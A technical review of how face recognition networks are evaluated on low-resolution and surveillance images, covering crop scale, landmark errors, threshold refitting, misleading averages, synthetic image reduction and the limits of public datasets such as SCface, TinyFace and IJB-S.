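Abdollahi Aghdam, Bozorgtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Factors for Improving Low Resolution Face Recognition*, tested eight networks on SCface, a set of surveillance pictures. The gallery held one sharp frontal portrait of each of 130 people. Five cameras photographed each person at three distances, giving 650 probes per distance. The researchers cropped the test faces to the face detector's box, either as drawn or widened by factors of up to 1.4, and resized them to the network's input size without aligning them on landmarks.

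The table gives the rank-one identification rate for two of the networks. The 50-layer network was trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of web photographs. The 100-layer network was trained on the same set and then on VGGFace2, in which about a fifth of the faces are less than 50 pixels wide.

| Distance from camera | 50 layers, original box | 50 layers, box × 1.3 | 100 layers, original box | 100 layers, box × 1.3 |
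|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 metres | 13.85% | 23.23% | 37.54% | 60.62% |
| 2.6 metres | 59.54% | 77.54% | 87.69% | 96.15% |
| 1.0 metre | 86.31% | 93.23% | 96.00% | 99.38% |

All eight networks improved at all three distances when faces were cropped with a wider box. With the same cameras and people, the 100-layer network at 4.2 metres got 394 of 650 searches right using the wider box, compared with 244 using the narrower one.

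The researchers always widened the gallery and probe boxes together, so these figures do not measure a mismatch between crops. Widening a box also makes the face smaller within the crop, and at the same time adds context, such as the outline of the head, and reduces enlargement. A box 30 pixels wide must be enlarged 3.7 times to reach 112 pixels, while a box 39 pixels wide needs only 2.9 times. Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues had expected the added context and reduced enlargement to improve results. Reduced enlargement seems the weaker reason, because the number of captured pixels on the face stays the same.

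The wider box may also help because it more closely resembles the landmark-aligned crops used to train the ArcFace-type networks in the study. On ICB-RW, a set of outdoor surveillance pictures with higher face resolution, the four ArcFace-type networks gained between 9 and 18 percentage points from the wider box, while the other four gained 4 points or less. These results are consistent with this explanation but only suggestive, because the two groups also differ in design and input size.

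Hurtik and Sochor changed the crop in the opposite direction, making three versions tighter than the standard template, in which the distance between the eyes is 31% of the crop width. All the crops were 112 pixels wide and uncompressed. The table gives the equal error rate of four networks.

| Eye distance as share of crop width | ArcFace | LVFace-L | TopoFR-R100 | EdgeFace-XS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
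| 31% (standard) | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.39% |
| 40% | 0.25% | 0.58% | 0.20% | 4.73% |
| 46% | 1.55% | 1.95% | 0.99% | 12.85% |
| 52% | 5.60% | 10.44% | 3.88% | 26.71% |

Enlarging the face from 31% to 46% of the crop, almost the same ratio as from 60% to 90% in the opening example, raised ArcFace's error rate almost fortyfold. EdgeFace-XS, the smallest network, had the largest absolute increase in errors, and its error rate was already 4.73% after the first step.

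The loss of pixels cannot explain the damage from tight crops, because a tighter crop puts more pixels on the inner face. On another set of photographs, Hurtik and Sochor kept the standard framing and reduced the crops from 224 to 112 pixels, and ArcFace's equal error rate rose from 0.20% to 0.21%. At 64 pixels it was still only 0.39%. They attribute the damage from tight crops to the missing hairline and jaw. However, the networks also received faces much larger than in training, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes. Hurtik and Sochor report a result for each crop setting, but no test of a tight probe against a standard gallery photograph.

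### Moving the eye positions in the probe alone

Dutta created a mismatch between gallery and probe by moving the hand-marked eye positions in the probes before alignment, leaving those in the training and enrolment photographs unchanged. He used frontal studio photographs from the Multi-PIE collection, all with the same lighting, and aligned them on the marked eyes to make crops of 64 by 80 pixels with the eyes 33 pixels apart. Each of 64 people had one enrolment photograph, and there were 256 probes.

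In one experiment, he moved both eye positions together, which shifts or rotates the face but keeps its size. In the other, he moved each one independently by a random amount, which also changes the scale. The table gives the average of the false match and false non-match rates (50% for guessing) at a threshold chosen with correct eye positions.

| Matcher | Correct positions | Both eyes 3 pixels sideways | Random errors, spread of 1 pixel | Random errors, spread of 3 pixels |
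|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 12% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
| Fisherfaces | 8% | 39% | 12% | 37% |
| Gabor-Jet | 1% | 8% | 5% | 33% |
| LGBPHS | 1% | 4% | 4% | 32% |
| ISV | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Random errors with a spread of 3 pixels move the midpoint between the eyes by about 3 pixels, much as the sideways shift does. They also typically rotate the face by about 7 degrees and change its size by about 13%. As a result, the error rates of Gabor-Jet and LGBPHS, which both measure texture with wavelet filters, rose from below 10% to about a third. Dutta concludes that most of the matchers tolerate shifts and rotations better than changes of scale. The table supports this for three of the five, although rotation could account for some of the difference. Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, which compare whole images pixel by pixel, did no worse with the random errors than with the shift. ISV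 was by far the most tolerant, probably because it models small blocks of the face independently.

Much of the increase in errors came from using a fixed threshold. After the 3-pixel shift, Gabor-Jet still gave nearly all mated pairs higher scores than non-mated pairs, with an area under the curve above 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation. Its error rate rose from 1% to 8% because the threshold stayed the same when the scores changed. In the most extreme case for ISV, a shift of 9 pixels in both directions and a rotation of 20 degrees, the error rate was 39% even though the area under the curve was still 0.98. A threshold chosen on well-aligned crops can therefore fail on other crops of the same photographs, even when the scores still separate mated from non-mated pairs.

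All five matchers predate deep networks. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel (2016) reported in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* that two early deep networks tolerated landmark errors of up to 10% of the distance between the eyes. That is about 3 pixels in Dutta's crops, enough to cover the disagreement between his human markers. For a face captured with 8 pixels between the eyes, however, 10% is less than one pixel, so even a good detector's error could exceed it.

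### What happens to a transformer without alignment

Vision transformers, a newer architecture, still depend on the template. Kim, Su and colleagues trained them on aligned crops and tested them on two versions of the same photographs. They aligned one version as usual. For the other, they resized the detector's box to 112 by 112 pixels, which leaves the face at whatever scale, position and angle it had in the box. The table gives accuracy on the frontal and profile pairs of CFP-FP, and the share of mated pairs accepted on IJB-C at a false match rate of 0.01%.

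| Network | CFP-FP, aligned | CFP-FP, unaligned | IJB-C, aligned | IJB-C, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 96.11% | 72.81% | 92.22% | 21.62% |
| With relative positions (iRPE) | 97.01% | 77.91% | 92.72% | 34.73% |
| With keypoints (KP-RPE) | 96.60% | 93.56% | 94.20% | 91.85% |

On IJB-C, the share of mated pairs that the ordinary transformer rejected rose from 8% to 78% when both photographs in each pair were left unaligned. The photographs were high-quality, so low resolution was not the main cause. Training had included random scaling and shifting of the crops, but this evidently did not prepare the network for so much variation. The test changed scale, position and rotation together, so the share of the increase due to scale alone is unknown.

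The keypoint version works by changing how the transformer handles position. A vision transformer divides the crop into small squares, in this case a grid of 14 by 14, and computes how strongly each square should draw on each of the others. An ordinary one adds a learned code to each square for its place in the grid, which ties it to the training template. Relative position encoding instead adds an offset to the score between squares i and j:

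eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / √d

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from the two squares, and bᵢⱼ is the offset. In the iRPE version, the offset depends on the distance and direction from one square to the other, not on whether they show both eyes or one eye and the background.

KP-RPE makes the offset depend on the face as well. For each square, it computes the offsets from ten numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances to the five landmarks. When the face is larger or off-centre, the landmarks move with it and the offsets change. The distances are essential, since a variant that used only the landmarks' coordinates, without relating them to each square, had 68.09% accuracy on unaligned CFP-FP, lower than the ordinary transformer.

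KP-RPE still needs a landmark detector, but landmark errors affect it less than they affect alignment, because each landmark contributes separately and a wrong one does not move the whole picture. When Kim, Su and colleagues added noise to the landmarks within what they consider a realistic range, accuracy on CFP-FP fell by about 1.5%. *SapiensID* (2025) proposes a network that does not use face alignment and can also process pictures of people whose faces are not visible.

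The gains are much smaller on real low-resolution photographs that have already gone through alignment. On TinyFace, KP-RPE raised the rank-one identification rate from 68.24% to 69.88%, and on IJB-S, a set of surveillance videos, from 59.60% to 63.44%. Both sets contain some badly aligned faces, but alignment probably worked for most of the others. KP-RPE also cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

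## Why a test at one scale can report false robustness

A match score depends on the scale of both faces, so a full test would report an error rate for every pairing of probe and gallery resolutions. Massoli and colleagues published such results for 28 pairings of seven resolutions. Many publications cover only a few pairings, and Knoche and colleagues criticise earlier work on cross-resolution matching for concentrating on one low resolution. It is easy to mistake a good result on one pairing for evidence about the others, and four common test designs make this mistake more likely.

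### Reducing both photographs equally

The simplest way to test a network on small faces is to shrink every photograph in a standard set to, say, 16 pixels and score the network on the usual pairs. A good score doesn't show that the network can match a 16-pixel street-camera face with a high-resolution custody portrait, because the test only compares small faces with other small faces.

Massoli and colleagues used one of the best networks of 2018 to score both kinds of pair on IJB-B, a set of web photographs and video frames. The table gives the share of mated pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%.

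| Smaller face | Other face the same size | Other face 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 16 pixels | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| 24 pixels | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| 32 pixels | 77.0% | 80.1% |
| 64 pixels | 88.3% | 89.0% |

The equal-resolution test overstates cross-resolution performance about tenfold at 16 pixels but slightly understates it at 32 pixels, so no fixed correction converts one result into the other. Even when the mismatch was only twofold, with one face at 16 pixels and the other at 32, the network accepted only 9.0% of mated pairs.

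The relation between the two tests' results also depends on the network. After Massoli and colleagues retrained theirs with reduced photographs, it accepted 67.0% of pairs with both faces at 16 pixels and 66.3% of pairs with one face at 16 pixels and the other sharp. At 8 pixels, the figures were 42.0% and 27.2%. The equal-resolution test would have predicted the new network's cross-resolution performance well at 16 pixels but poorly at 8, and finding this out required scoring the cross-resolution pairs.

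Whether accuracy is lower with one face reduced or with both also depends on the photographs. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, tested a compact network trained on sharp faces and averaged its accuracy over reduced sizes from 56 to 7 pixels. On LFW, it classified 82.21% of pairs correctly with one face reduced and 84.83% with both reduced. On AgeDB, it classified 76.76% correctly with one reduced and 72.60% with both. They describe pairs with two reduced faces as consistently harder, which is true of most of their averages but not of this network on LFW.

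Some public benchmarks have the same limitation. All the faces in TinyFace are small. Half of the labelled photographs serve as probes, and the other half go into the gallery with many unlabelled faces. A high TinyFace score therefore shows that a network can find a small face among other small faces, not that it can match one with a portrait. Massoli and colleagues' original network ranked the right person first for 45.2% of TinyFace probes, but for only 3.2% of IJB-B probes reduced to 16 pixels and searched against a full-resolution gallery. The two tests use different photographs and galleries, so the resolution mismatch may not explain the whole gap. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low Resolution Face Recognition* (2023) treats same-resolution and cross-resolution matching as separate problems.

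### Testing only at the size used in training

Knoche and colleagues trained a separate network for each image size from 5 to 22 pixels, and two more for 28 and 56 pixels. For each network, they reduced half the photographs in every training batch to its size, enlarged them again and left the other half sharp. Each network did well at its own size. The 16-pixel network, for instance, classified 98.17% of LFW pairs correctly at 16 pixels.

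That figure alone does not show robustness to low resolution, because the advantage came from testing the network at the size it was trained for. The network trained for 7 pixels did best at exactly 7 pixels and worse at the sizes next to it, and the one trained for 14 pixels was strongest, relative to the others, at exactly 14. The same happened with a second training method, which gave the network a sharp and a reduced copy of each photograph and penalised the distance between their embeddings. At each of these small sizes, the best choice was generally a network trained for that size.

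Training on several sizes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Knoche and colleagues trained another network on a mixture of 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 pixels, and its accuracy, averaged over five test sets, had a marked peak at 14. They suggest that the peak occurred because the training mixture included this size. The published paper reports the same effect at 7, 28 and 56 pixels, while their preprint says that it is not visible at those sizes. In either case, a test at 14 pixels alone would make the network look more robust than it is.

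The width of a face in pixels changes with its distance from the camera. A face that is 14 pixels wide at 8 metres is 16 pixels wide at 7 metres and about 12 at 9 metres, so one step towards or away from the camera is enough to move it off the peak.

A test can also overstate robustness if its small faces are made in much the same way as those used in training. Luevano and colleagues trained copies of the compact network on photographs they had reduced and enlarged in different ways, then tested the copies on artificially reduced pairs and on TinyFace, whose faces were small to begin with. The first column of figures gives average accuracy with one face reduced. The other two give the rank-one identification rate on TinyFace with two alignment methods.

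| Training photographs | Artificially reduced pairs | TinyFace, learned aligner | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 78.85% | 59.66% | 54.48% |
| Reduced to 56 pixels | 80.25% | 61.40% | 56.14% |
| Reduced to 28 pixels | 80.74% | 57.16% | 55.69% |

The 28-pixel training was the best of the three on artificial pairs. On the real small faces in TinyFace, it came last with one aligner and second with the other. The 28-pixel training was also slightly ahead on artificial pairs with both faces reduced, so the reversal doesn't come from TinyFace comparing small faces with small faces. Anyone who chose a network by its results on artificial pairs would have picked the wrong one for TinyFace.

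### Refitting the threshold for every resolution

Testers usually measure accuracy on LFW and similar sets with a procedure that *UniTSFace* (2023) describes. They divide the pairs into ten parts and score each part using the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the other nine, so no pair influences the threshold used to score it. However, when all ten parts contain faces of the same reduced size, the threshold is still tailored to that size.

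Knoche and colleagues used this procedure separately at each resolution. A curve drawn from such results describes a system whose operator resets the threshold for every face size, though it appears to show how a deployed system's accuracy would fall as faces get smaller. Acceptance rates at a stated false match rate have the same problem if the tester computes them separately for each resolution, as in Massoli and colleagues' grid, because each cell then has its own threshold.

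Keeping the threshold fixed gives a very different result. The table applies a cosine distance threshold of 0.6, which suits sharp pairs, to Knoche and colleagues' average distances at the smallest image sizes.

| Pair | Average distance | Decision at 0.6 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face very small, same person | Near 1 | Reject | No |
| One face very small, different people | Near 1 | Reject | Yes |
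| Both faces very small, same person | Near 0.1 | Accept | Yes |
| Both faces very small, different people | Near 0.1 | Accept | No |

An average doesn't say how many pairs fall on each side of the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of each type fall on the same side as their average, and that a test has 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated pairs. With one small face, the system rejects 950 mated pairs and accepts 50 non-mated ones. With two small faces, it rejects 50 mated pairs and accepts 950 non-mated ones. When the two types are equally numerous,

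accuracy = 1 − (FNMR + FMR) / 2

which gives 1 − (0.95 + 0.05)/2, or 50%, in both cases. The accuracy is no better than guessing either way, but the errors are opposite. A door that compared a very small camera face with a sharp enrolment portrait would lock out nearly everyone entitled to enter. If the enrolment picture were just as small, the door would open for nearly anyone. (One sentence in the published paper assigns these two outcomes the other way round, which contradicts the distances it reports.)

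Refitting can also make a remedy look safer than it is. With the network trained for 7 pixels, the distances between sharp and 7-pixel faces ranged from almost 0 to about 0.1. Mated pairs tended to have smaller distances, so a threshold within that range gave much better accuracy than the original network had. But an operator who installed the new network and kept the old threshold of 0.6 would accept almost every stranger at 7 pixels.

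Pangelinan and colleagues measured how much refitting the threshold helps when a system has to decide whether the man in a probe is enrolled. They compared a fixed threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.495 chosen on sharp probes, with a new threshold chosen for each condition. The table covers the gallery of 12,500 people. Accuracy is the average of the share of enrolled men accepted and the share of unenrolled men rejected.

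| Probe | Enrolled men accepted, fixed threshold | Accuracy, fixed threshold | Refitted threshold | Enrolled men accepted, refitted | Accuracy, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 18 pixels | 33.0% | 66.5% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| 14 pixels | 0.9% | 50.4% | 0.322 | 64.1% | 64.8% |

A paper that refitted the threshold could report 89.4% accuracy at 18 pixels, while an operator using the same network with a fixed threshold would get 66.5% and miss two-thirds of the enrolled men. Lowering the threshold also lets wrong matches through. Across all the galleries at 14 pixels, the top match was the right man in only 66% to 84% of the searches for enrolled men that passed the refitted threshold.

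Pangelinan and colleagues call the refitted threshold an oracle, because choosing it requires knowing the condition of the probes and which of them show enrolled people. Refitted results would be relevant to a system that measures face resolution and looks up a threshold for it, provided that the test used the same lookup rule. But other conditions also affect scores, and Pangelinan and colleagues consider adjusting the threshold for each probe infeasible in practice. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) is stricter and sets a single threshold for all of a test's conditions together, using a separate group of people.

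Even when a test reports both error rates, its choice of image pairs can mislead. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that false negatives rose as images got worse, most of all with blur and reduced resolution. False positives were most common when images were close to their original quality. But Knoche and colleagues' distances suggest that poor images are also at risk of false matches when both images are equally poor and the threshold was set for sharp ones.

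### Reporting a single average

An average over many resolutions can also mislead, because it depends on how many sizes of each kind went into it. Knoche and colleagues also ran their LFW test with widths drawn uniformly at random from 5 to 112 pixels. The table compares their original network with one trained on pairs of sharp and reduced copies at several sizes.

| Width of the smaller face | Number of widths in the range | Original network | Network trained on paired copies |
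|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 pixels | 6 | 77.57% | 91.50% |
| 11 to 40 pixels | 30 | 95.89% | 96.98% |
| 41 to 112 pixels | 72 | 99.20% | 97.35% |
| All widths | 108 | 96.86% | 96.76% |

The averages in the bottom row are practically equal, with the original network slightly ahead. Yet on the smallest faces the original makes more than two and a half times as many errors as the other network. The smallest range supplies only 6 of the 108 widths, so the other network's gain of almost 14 percentage points there raises its average by less than 0.8 points. The largest range, where the original made very few errors, supplies 72 widths and so determines two-thirds of the average. A loss of less than 2 points in that range lowers the other network's average by 1.2 points.

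Few cameras capture faces of every width equally often, so an operator can't rely on the published average to choose a network for a particular camera. If half the faces from a camera were 5 to 10 pixels wide, 30% were 11 to 40 and 20% were larger, the same figures would give the original network about 87% and the other network about 94%. At a reception desk where all faces are large, the original would be the better choice.

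Sometimes the average is not close to the result under any condition. In Massoli and colleagues' grid for their original network, the mean acceptance rate over the 28 pairings is 43.5%, but none of the 28 rates lies between 25% and 57%. The network worked moderately well or failed badly depending on the two image sizes, and a reader who saw only the mean would expect mediocre performance everywhere.

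### When one scale is enough

A test at one scale is adequate when the system will only be used at that scale. At a staffed gate with a fixed camera, a marked place to stand and enrolment photographs from one source, the probe and gallery resolutions hardly vary. Pairs collected at that gate and scored at the threshold it will use measure how accurate the system will be there. The probe and gallery photographs may differ in resolution, as long as the test pairs differ in the same way. Knoche and colleagues even recommend a network trained for a single size when the resolution is known and fixed.

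How strictly distance must be controlled depends on the size of the faces in pixels. Suppose people stand between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from the camera. If a face is 150 pixels wide at 1 metre, it will range from 125 to about 188 pixels, and Knoche and colleagues' measurements suggest that this variation should make almost no difference to accuracy. With a camera that records the face at 30 pixels wide at 1 metre, the range would be 25 to about 38 pixels, where accuracy is sensitive to size, so that setup needs tests at several face sizes even though its layout is identical.

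Evidence on thresholds rather than resolution supports the same distinction. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) set thresholds on computer-generated faces and applied them to two collections of real ones. The table gives the share of mated pairs rejected at thresholds meant to produce each of two false match rates.

| Intended false match rate | Controlled frontal portraits | Frontal photographs with varied expression and lighting |
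|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.001% | 2.6% | 53.0% |

The thresholds carried over fairly well to portraits taken under controlled conditions, especially the looser one, but failed on the more varied photographs. Apila places the European Union's new border system between the two, because it only partly standardises how photographs are taken. A single test may therefore suit a border gate less clearly than it appears.

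An adequate test can also become outdated. If the gate's operator starts accepting enrolment photographs from phones, replaces the lens or moves the camera back, the old result no longer covers the pairs that the system scores.

A test at one scale can also refute a general claim, though it can't establish one. Suppose a vendor says that a system works at any resolution. If the system rejects most mated pairs in which one of the two faces is 16 pixels wide at the vendor's own threshold, the claim is false.

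## Choosing or making test photographs at several scales

To measure error rates at several face resolutions, a tester can shrink sharp photographs or use photographs taken from different distances. Shrinking changes only the resolution, so any change in the match score is due to resolution. Photographs taken from different distances show what a camera delivers, but a distant face is usually also blurrier and noisier than a near one. Knoche and colleagues shrank their photographs because a camera takes each picture at only one resolution, and they knew of no large collection with the same photographs at several resolutions.

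### Shrinking a photograph

The usual recipe starts from an aligned crop at the network's input size, in this case 112 by 112 pixels:

1. Blur the crop just enough to remove detail too fine for the target width of r pixels (anti-aliasing).
2. Reduce the crop to r by r pixels.
3. Enlarge the result to 112 by 112 pixels, so that the network accepts it.

Knoche and colleagues write this as

I_LR = F_up,112( F_down,r( I_HR ) )

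where I_HR is the sharp crop, F_down,r covers the first two steps, F_up,112 is the enlargement and I_LR is the finished test image. They use bicubic interpolation in both directions. Other choices produce a different image at the same nominal width, so "reduced to 14 pixels" is not enough information for anyone to repeat a test.

The original photograph must contain more detail than the target width can hold. If a face captured at 40 pixels wide was later enlarged to 112, reducing it to 56 removes almost no detail, so the network will seem robust at 56 pixels. When the captured size is unknown, Knoche estimates image quality with two programs. BRISQUE looks for unnatural patterns in local brightness, while SER-FIQ runs the face through random parts of a recognition network and measures how much the embeddings vary. Both give a quality score rather than a pixel count, so they can flag a doubtful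 original but can't replace a record of its captured size.

Reducing an image without anti-aliasing can add false detail, for example when a row of twelve pixels with fine stripes is reduced to four.

| Method | Resulting brightness values |
|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200 |
| Keep the middle pixel of every three | 200, 0, 200, 0 |
| Average every three pixels | 67, 133, 67, 133 |
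| Ideal anti-aliasing | 100, 100, 100, 100 |

Without anti-aliasing, the reduced row has stripes as strong as the original ones and three times as wide. On a face, this could turn the fine texture of a beard or eyebrow into bold bands. Simple averaging weakens the false stripes but doesn't eliminate them. Knoche and colleagues saw something similar when they averaged the pixel differences between original and reduced crops over whole test sets. As expected, the differences were largest around the eyes, nose and mouth, but there was also a faint grid, which they attribute to aliasing that their filter had not removed.

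Resizing methods with the same name can differ between software libraries. Pillow applies anti-aliasing when it reduces an image with bicubic interpolation, but OpenCV does not. A test report should therefore name the library and its settings as well as the method.

The enlargement method also matters. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 40 and 200, enlarging them by a factor of four gives 40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200 with the nearest-neighbour method and 40, 40, 60, 100, 140, 180, 200, 200 with the bilinear one. The nearest-neighbour method creates a hard edge that the camera never recorded, and the network may respond to it. Bicubic interpolation, which uses the 16 nearest pixels, can overshoot and leave a faint halo along edges. Knoche used bicubic enlargement in his resolution tests but bilinear in a later training method, so even one author's results may come from slightly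 different images. The best method for a test is the one the deployed front end uses, because real small faces will be enlarged that way before they reach the network.

Compression belongs between reduction and enlargement, because a camera compresses the frame before anyone crops the face. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a face 14 pixels wide spans about two blocks. After the face is enlarged to 112 pixels, each block is 64 pixels wide, more than half the crop's width. If the tester enlarges the face before saving it as a JPEG, each block is only 8 pixels wide in an already smooth picture, and compression does much less harm. A tester who doesn't want to study compression should save every intermediate image in a lossless format such as PNG.

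Noise also has to be added after the crop is reduced. Going from 112 pixels across to 14 averages about 64 original pixels into each new one, which would cut random noise added to the sharp crop to an eighth of its strength, whereas a real camera's noise affects each captured pixel in full.

To test crop scale, the tester should cut each crop afresh from the original photograph, using a template with the eyes closer together or farther apart, as Hurtik and Sochor did. Shrinking a finished crop and filling the gap with black would also change the face's scale, but the artificial border might itself affect the score.

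### What captured photographs add

The survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (Li, Flynn and colleagues, 2018) lists four processes that degrade a face image: blur, low resolution, compression and similar artefacts, and noise. A real surveillance picture can have all four, while a synthetic one usually simulates only one. Quality also depends on more than resolution, and the survey shows a face of 110 by 90 pixels that is poor because of blur alone.

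The survey also covers two direct comparisons of real and synthetic small faces. Xu and colleagues photographed faces with high-definition and surveillance cameras at different distances, then compared faces captured at a small size to faces they had reduced from larger ones. They concluded that the reduced faces did not represent the captured ones well. Peng and colleagues also found that recognition performance differed between real and synthetic small faces. Knoche and colleagues cite a finding that bicubic reduction differs significantly from the blur of a real camera.

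These studies are old for this field, but the problem remains. In Luevano and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the training method that worked best on artificially reduced pairs was not the best on the naturally small faces of TinyFace.

Adding other kinds of damage to the reduced images makes them more realistic and usually harder to recognise. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance*, tested a system that finds pictures of people from written descriptions. The system ranked a correct picture first for 61.8% of descriptions when every picture was reduced to the smallest size, and for 57.0% when compression, blur, low light and noise were added. The drop suggests that a test based on reduction alone gives an optimistic result, though the size of the drop may differ for faces because these pictures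 show whole bodies.

Some effects of distance are hard to add by computer. A nose that is 10 cm closer to the lens than the ears looks 31% larger relative to them from 0.32 metres away, but only 4% larger from 2.70 metres. Li and colleagues describe an experiment with these two distances in which people became worse at matching unfamiliar faces, even though all the pictures were the same size. A selfie reduced to 20 pixels keeps its close-up proportions, so the face looks less flat than it would in a street camera's picture.

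With captured photographs, however, researchers can rarely tell which of these effects caused an error. If accuracy is lower at 4 metres than at 1 metre, the cause may be pixel count, focus, lighting or camera angle. A careful design can separate some of these causes. For example, Komaty and colleagues filmed the same people from the same place with and without a zoom lens, which changed the pixel count far more than anything else.

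A tester can also shrink sharp photographs of the same people until the faces are as wide in pixels as the captured ones, then score both sets against the same gallery. If the captured faces do much worse, something besides pixel count is contributing to the problem, and a camera with more pixels may not solve it.

### Shrinking before and after face detection

The recipe above shrinks a crop that the software has already aligned using landmarks from the sharp photograph. A deployed system first has to find the small face and its landmarks. Li and colleagues report that the best detectors of the time did very well on faces typically larger than 20 by 20 pixels, and that most landmark finders had been trained on high-quality faces and could be expected to fail on poor ones. Newer detectors may find smaller faces, but a test on ready-made crops would not show this.

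Knoche acknowledges that a face 5 pixels wide is too small for landmark detection, so a real system could not produce the aligned crops he tested at that size. The European camera standard he cites requires only one pixel per 40 mm to detect a person in a scene, which is also about 5 pixels across an aligned crop. A camera that meets this requirement can therefore still be useless for face matching.

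If the tester reduces the whole photograph before detection, the test includes these failures. To shrink the 224-pixel face in a 600 by 800 pixel portrait to 24 pixels, the tester multiplies both dimensions of the portrait by 24/224, which gives a picture of about 64 by 86 pixels. Some detectors enlarge small files before searching them, which would make the face easier to find than in a street-camera frame. The tester can avoid this by placing the reduced portrait on a plain background with the dimensions of a real frame, although the background will still be simpler than a street.

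Running both versions on the same photographs is useful because reducing them after alignment tests only the matching network, while reducing them before detection tests the whole system. If results at 20 pixels are good in the first test but not in the second, a better detector may help more than a new network.

Missed faces must stay in the count. If the front end misses either face in a mated pair, the system can't accept the pair, so the result is a false non-match:

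FNMR_system = m + (1 − m) × FNMR_found

Here m is the share of mated pairs with at least one missed face, and FNMR_found is the false non-match rate among the remaining pairs. The following figures are invented and assume 1,000 mated pairs at each size.

| Face width | Pairs with a missed face | Pairs found but rejected | FNMR among pairs found | FNMR of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 0 | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
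| 14 pixels | 600 | 30 | 7.5% | 63.0% |

A report that left out the faces the detector missed would show a slight improvement at 14 pixels, because the detector kept only the 400 easiest pairs. The same mistake can make the worse of two systems look better, since a front end that discards every difficult face leaves its matcher with only easy faces to compare.

Non-mated pairs with a missed face count as correctly rejected, so misses lower the system's false match rate. A detector that finds nothing would have a false match rate of zero, so testers need to report the false match and false non-match rates together. A search counts as failed if the detector misses the face in the probe, or if every gallery photograph of the person being searched for failed at enrolment. The tester should also count a face as missed if the detector returns a poster or a bystander instead.

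The results should also list the number of misses separately. A system at a door can prompt the person to step closer, but nobody can retake recorded street footage. Results for faces that an operator marked by hand should go in a separate row.

Readers can sometimes tell from a published percentage whether researchers followed this rule. The SCface rates that Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues report for the detector's original box and for the box widened 1.3 times all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 650, the full number of probes at each distance. In those tests, they evidently kept probes in the denominator even when the face was difficult to find.

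### What the public datasets can answer

A dataset of small faces is not necessarily a cross-resolution test. The table covers seven that appear often in research on low-resolution matching.

| Dataset | What a test compares | Cross-resolution? | Size of the small faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCface | Indoor surveillance picture with studio portrait | Yes | About 32 pixels at 4.20 metres and 48 at 2.60 metres |
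| ICB-RW | Outdoor surveillance picture with studio portrait | Different quality, similar pixel count | Similar to the gallery |
| XQLFW | Two web photographs of different quality | Yes, largely by artificial degradation | Varies |
| TinyFace | Two small faces from web photographs | No | 20 by 16 pixels on average |
| QMUL-SurvFace | Two surveillance pictures | No | Small in both pictures |
| IJB-S | Surveillance video with portraits or with other video | Depends on the protocol | Varies with distance |
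| BRIAR | Long-range or drone footage with close-up enrolment pictures | Yes | 15 to 100 pixels between the eyes |

SCface, which has images of 130 people from five cameras at three distances, comes closest to the street-camera problem. A tester can compare distances while keeping the person and camera the same. Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues matched the three distances to 32, 48 and 64 pixels, the nearest sizes on a list whose largest size was 64. A face 32 pixels wide at 4.20 metres would be about 134 pixels wide at 1.00 metre, so the closest faces are probably much larger than 64 pixels.

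SCface is too small to test strict thresholds. Comparing each of the 650 probes at one distance with the 129 other people in the gallery gives 83,850 non-mated pairs. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, that means about eight false matches, and at one in a million, most likely none. Some researchers train on 50 of the people and test on the other 80. Their results are not comparable with tests on all 130, because their rank-one rates come from a smaller gallery and their networks were trained on pictures from the same cameras.

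ICB-RW contains one studio portrait and five outdoor pictures of each of 90 people. Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues left its gallery photographs at their original size because their resolution already matched that of the probes. The probes differ from the gallery in lighting, pose, expression, focus and motion blur, and some faces are partly covered. A poor result on ICB-RW is therefore evidence about outdoor surveillance in general, but only weak evidence about the effect of pixel count.

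XQLFW contains 6,000 pairs from 7,263 photographs of 3,743 people. It is useful for quickly comparing networks on pairs of unequal quality, but much of the difference in quality is artificial, so it shares the weaknesses of synthetic reduction. If half the pairs are non-mated, as in LFW, the 3,000 non-mated pairs are too few to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000.

TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace test small faces against small faces. The QMUL-SurvFace verification test has 10,638 pairs from 5,319 people. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, note that surveillance datasets often use low-resolution images for both gallery and probe, to represent people who did not cooperate when either image was taken. Such tests suit an investigator who wants to link two pieces of street footage, but they do not show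 whether the footage would match a custody photograph.

IJB-S can address both questions, because it has separate protocols for comparing surveillance video with a single portrait, with several enrolment photographs and with other surveillance video. If a paper gives one IJB-S figure without naming the protocol, readers can't tell which question it addresses. BRIAR is the most relevant set for cameras hundreds of metres away, though air turbulence and steep angles make it hard to attribute recognition errors to resolution.

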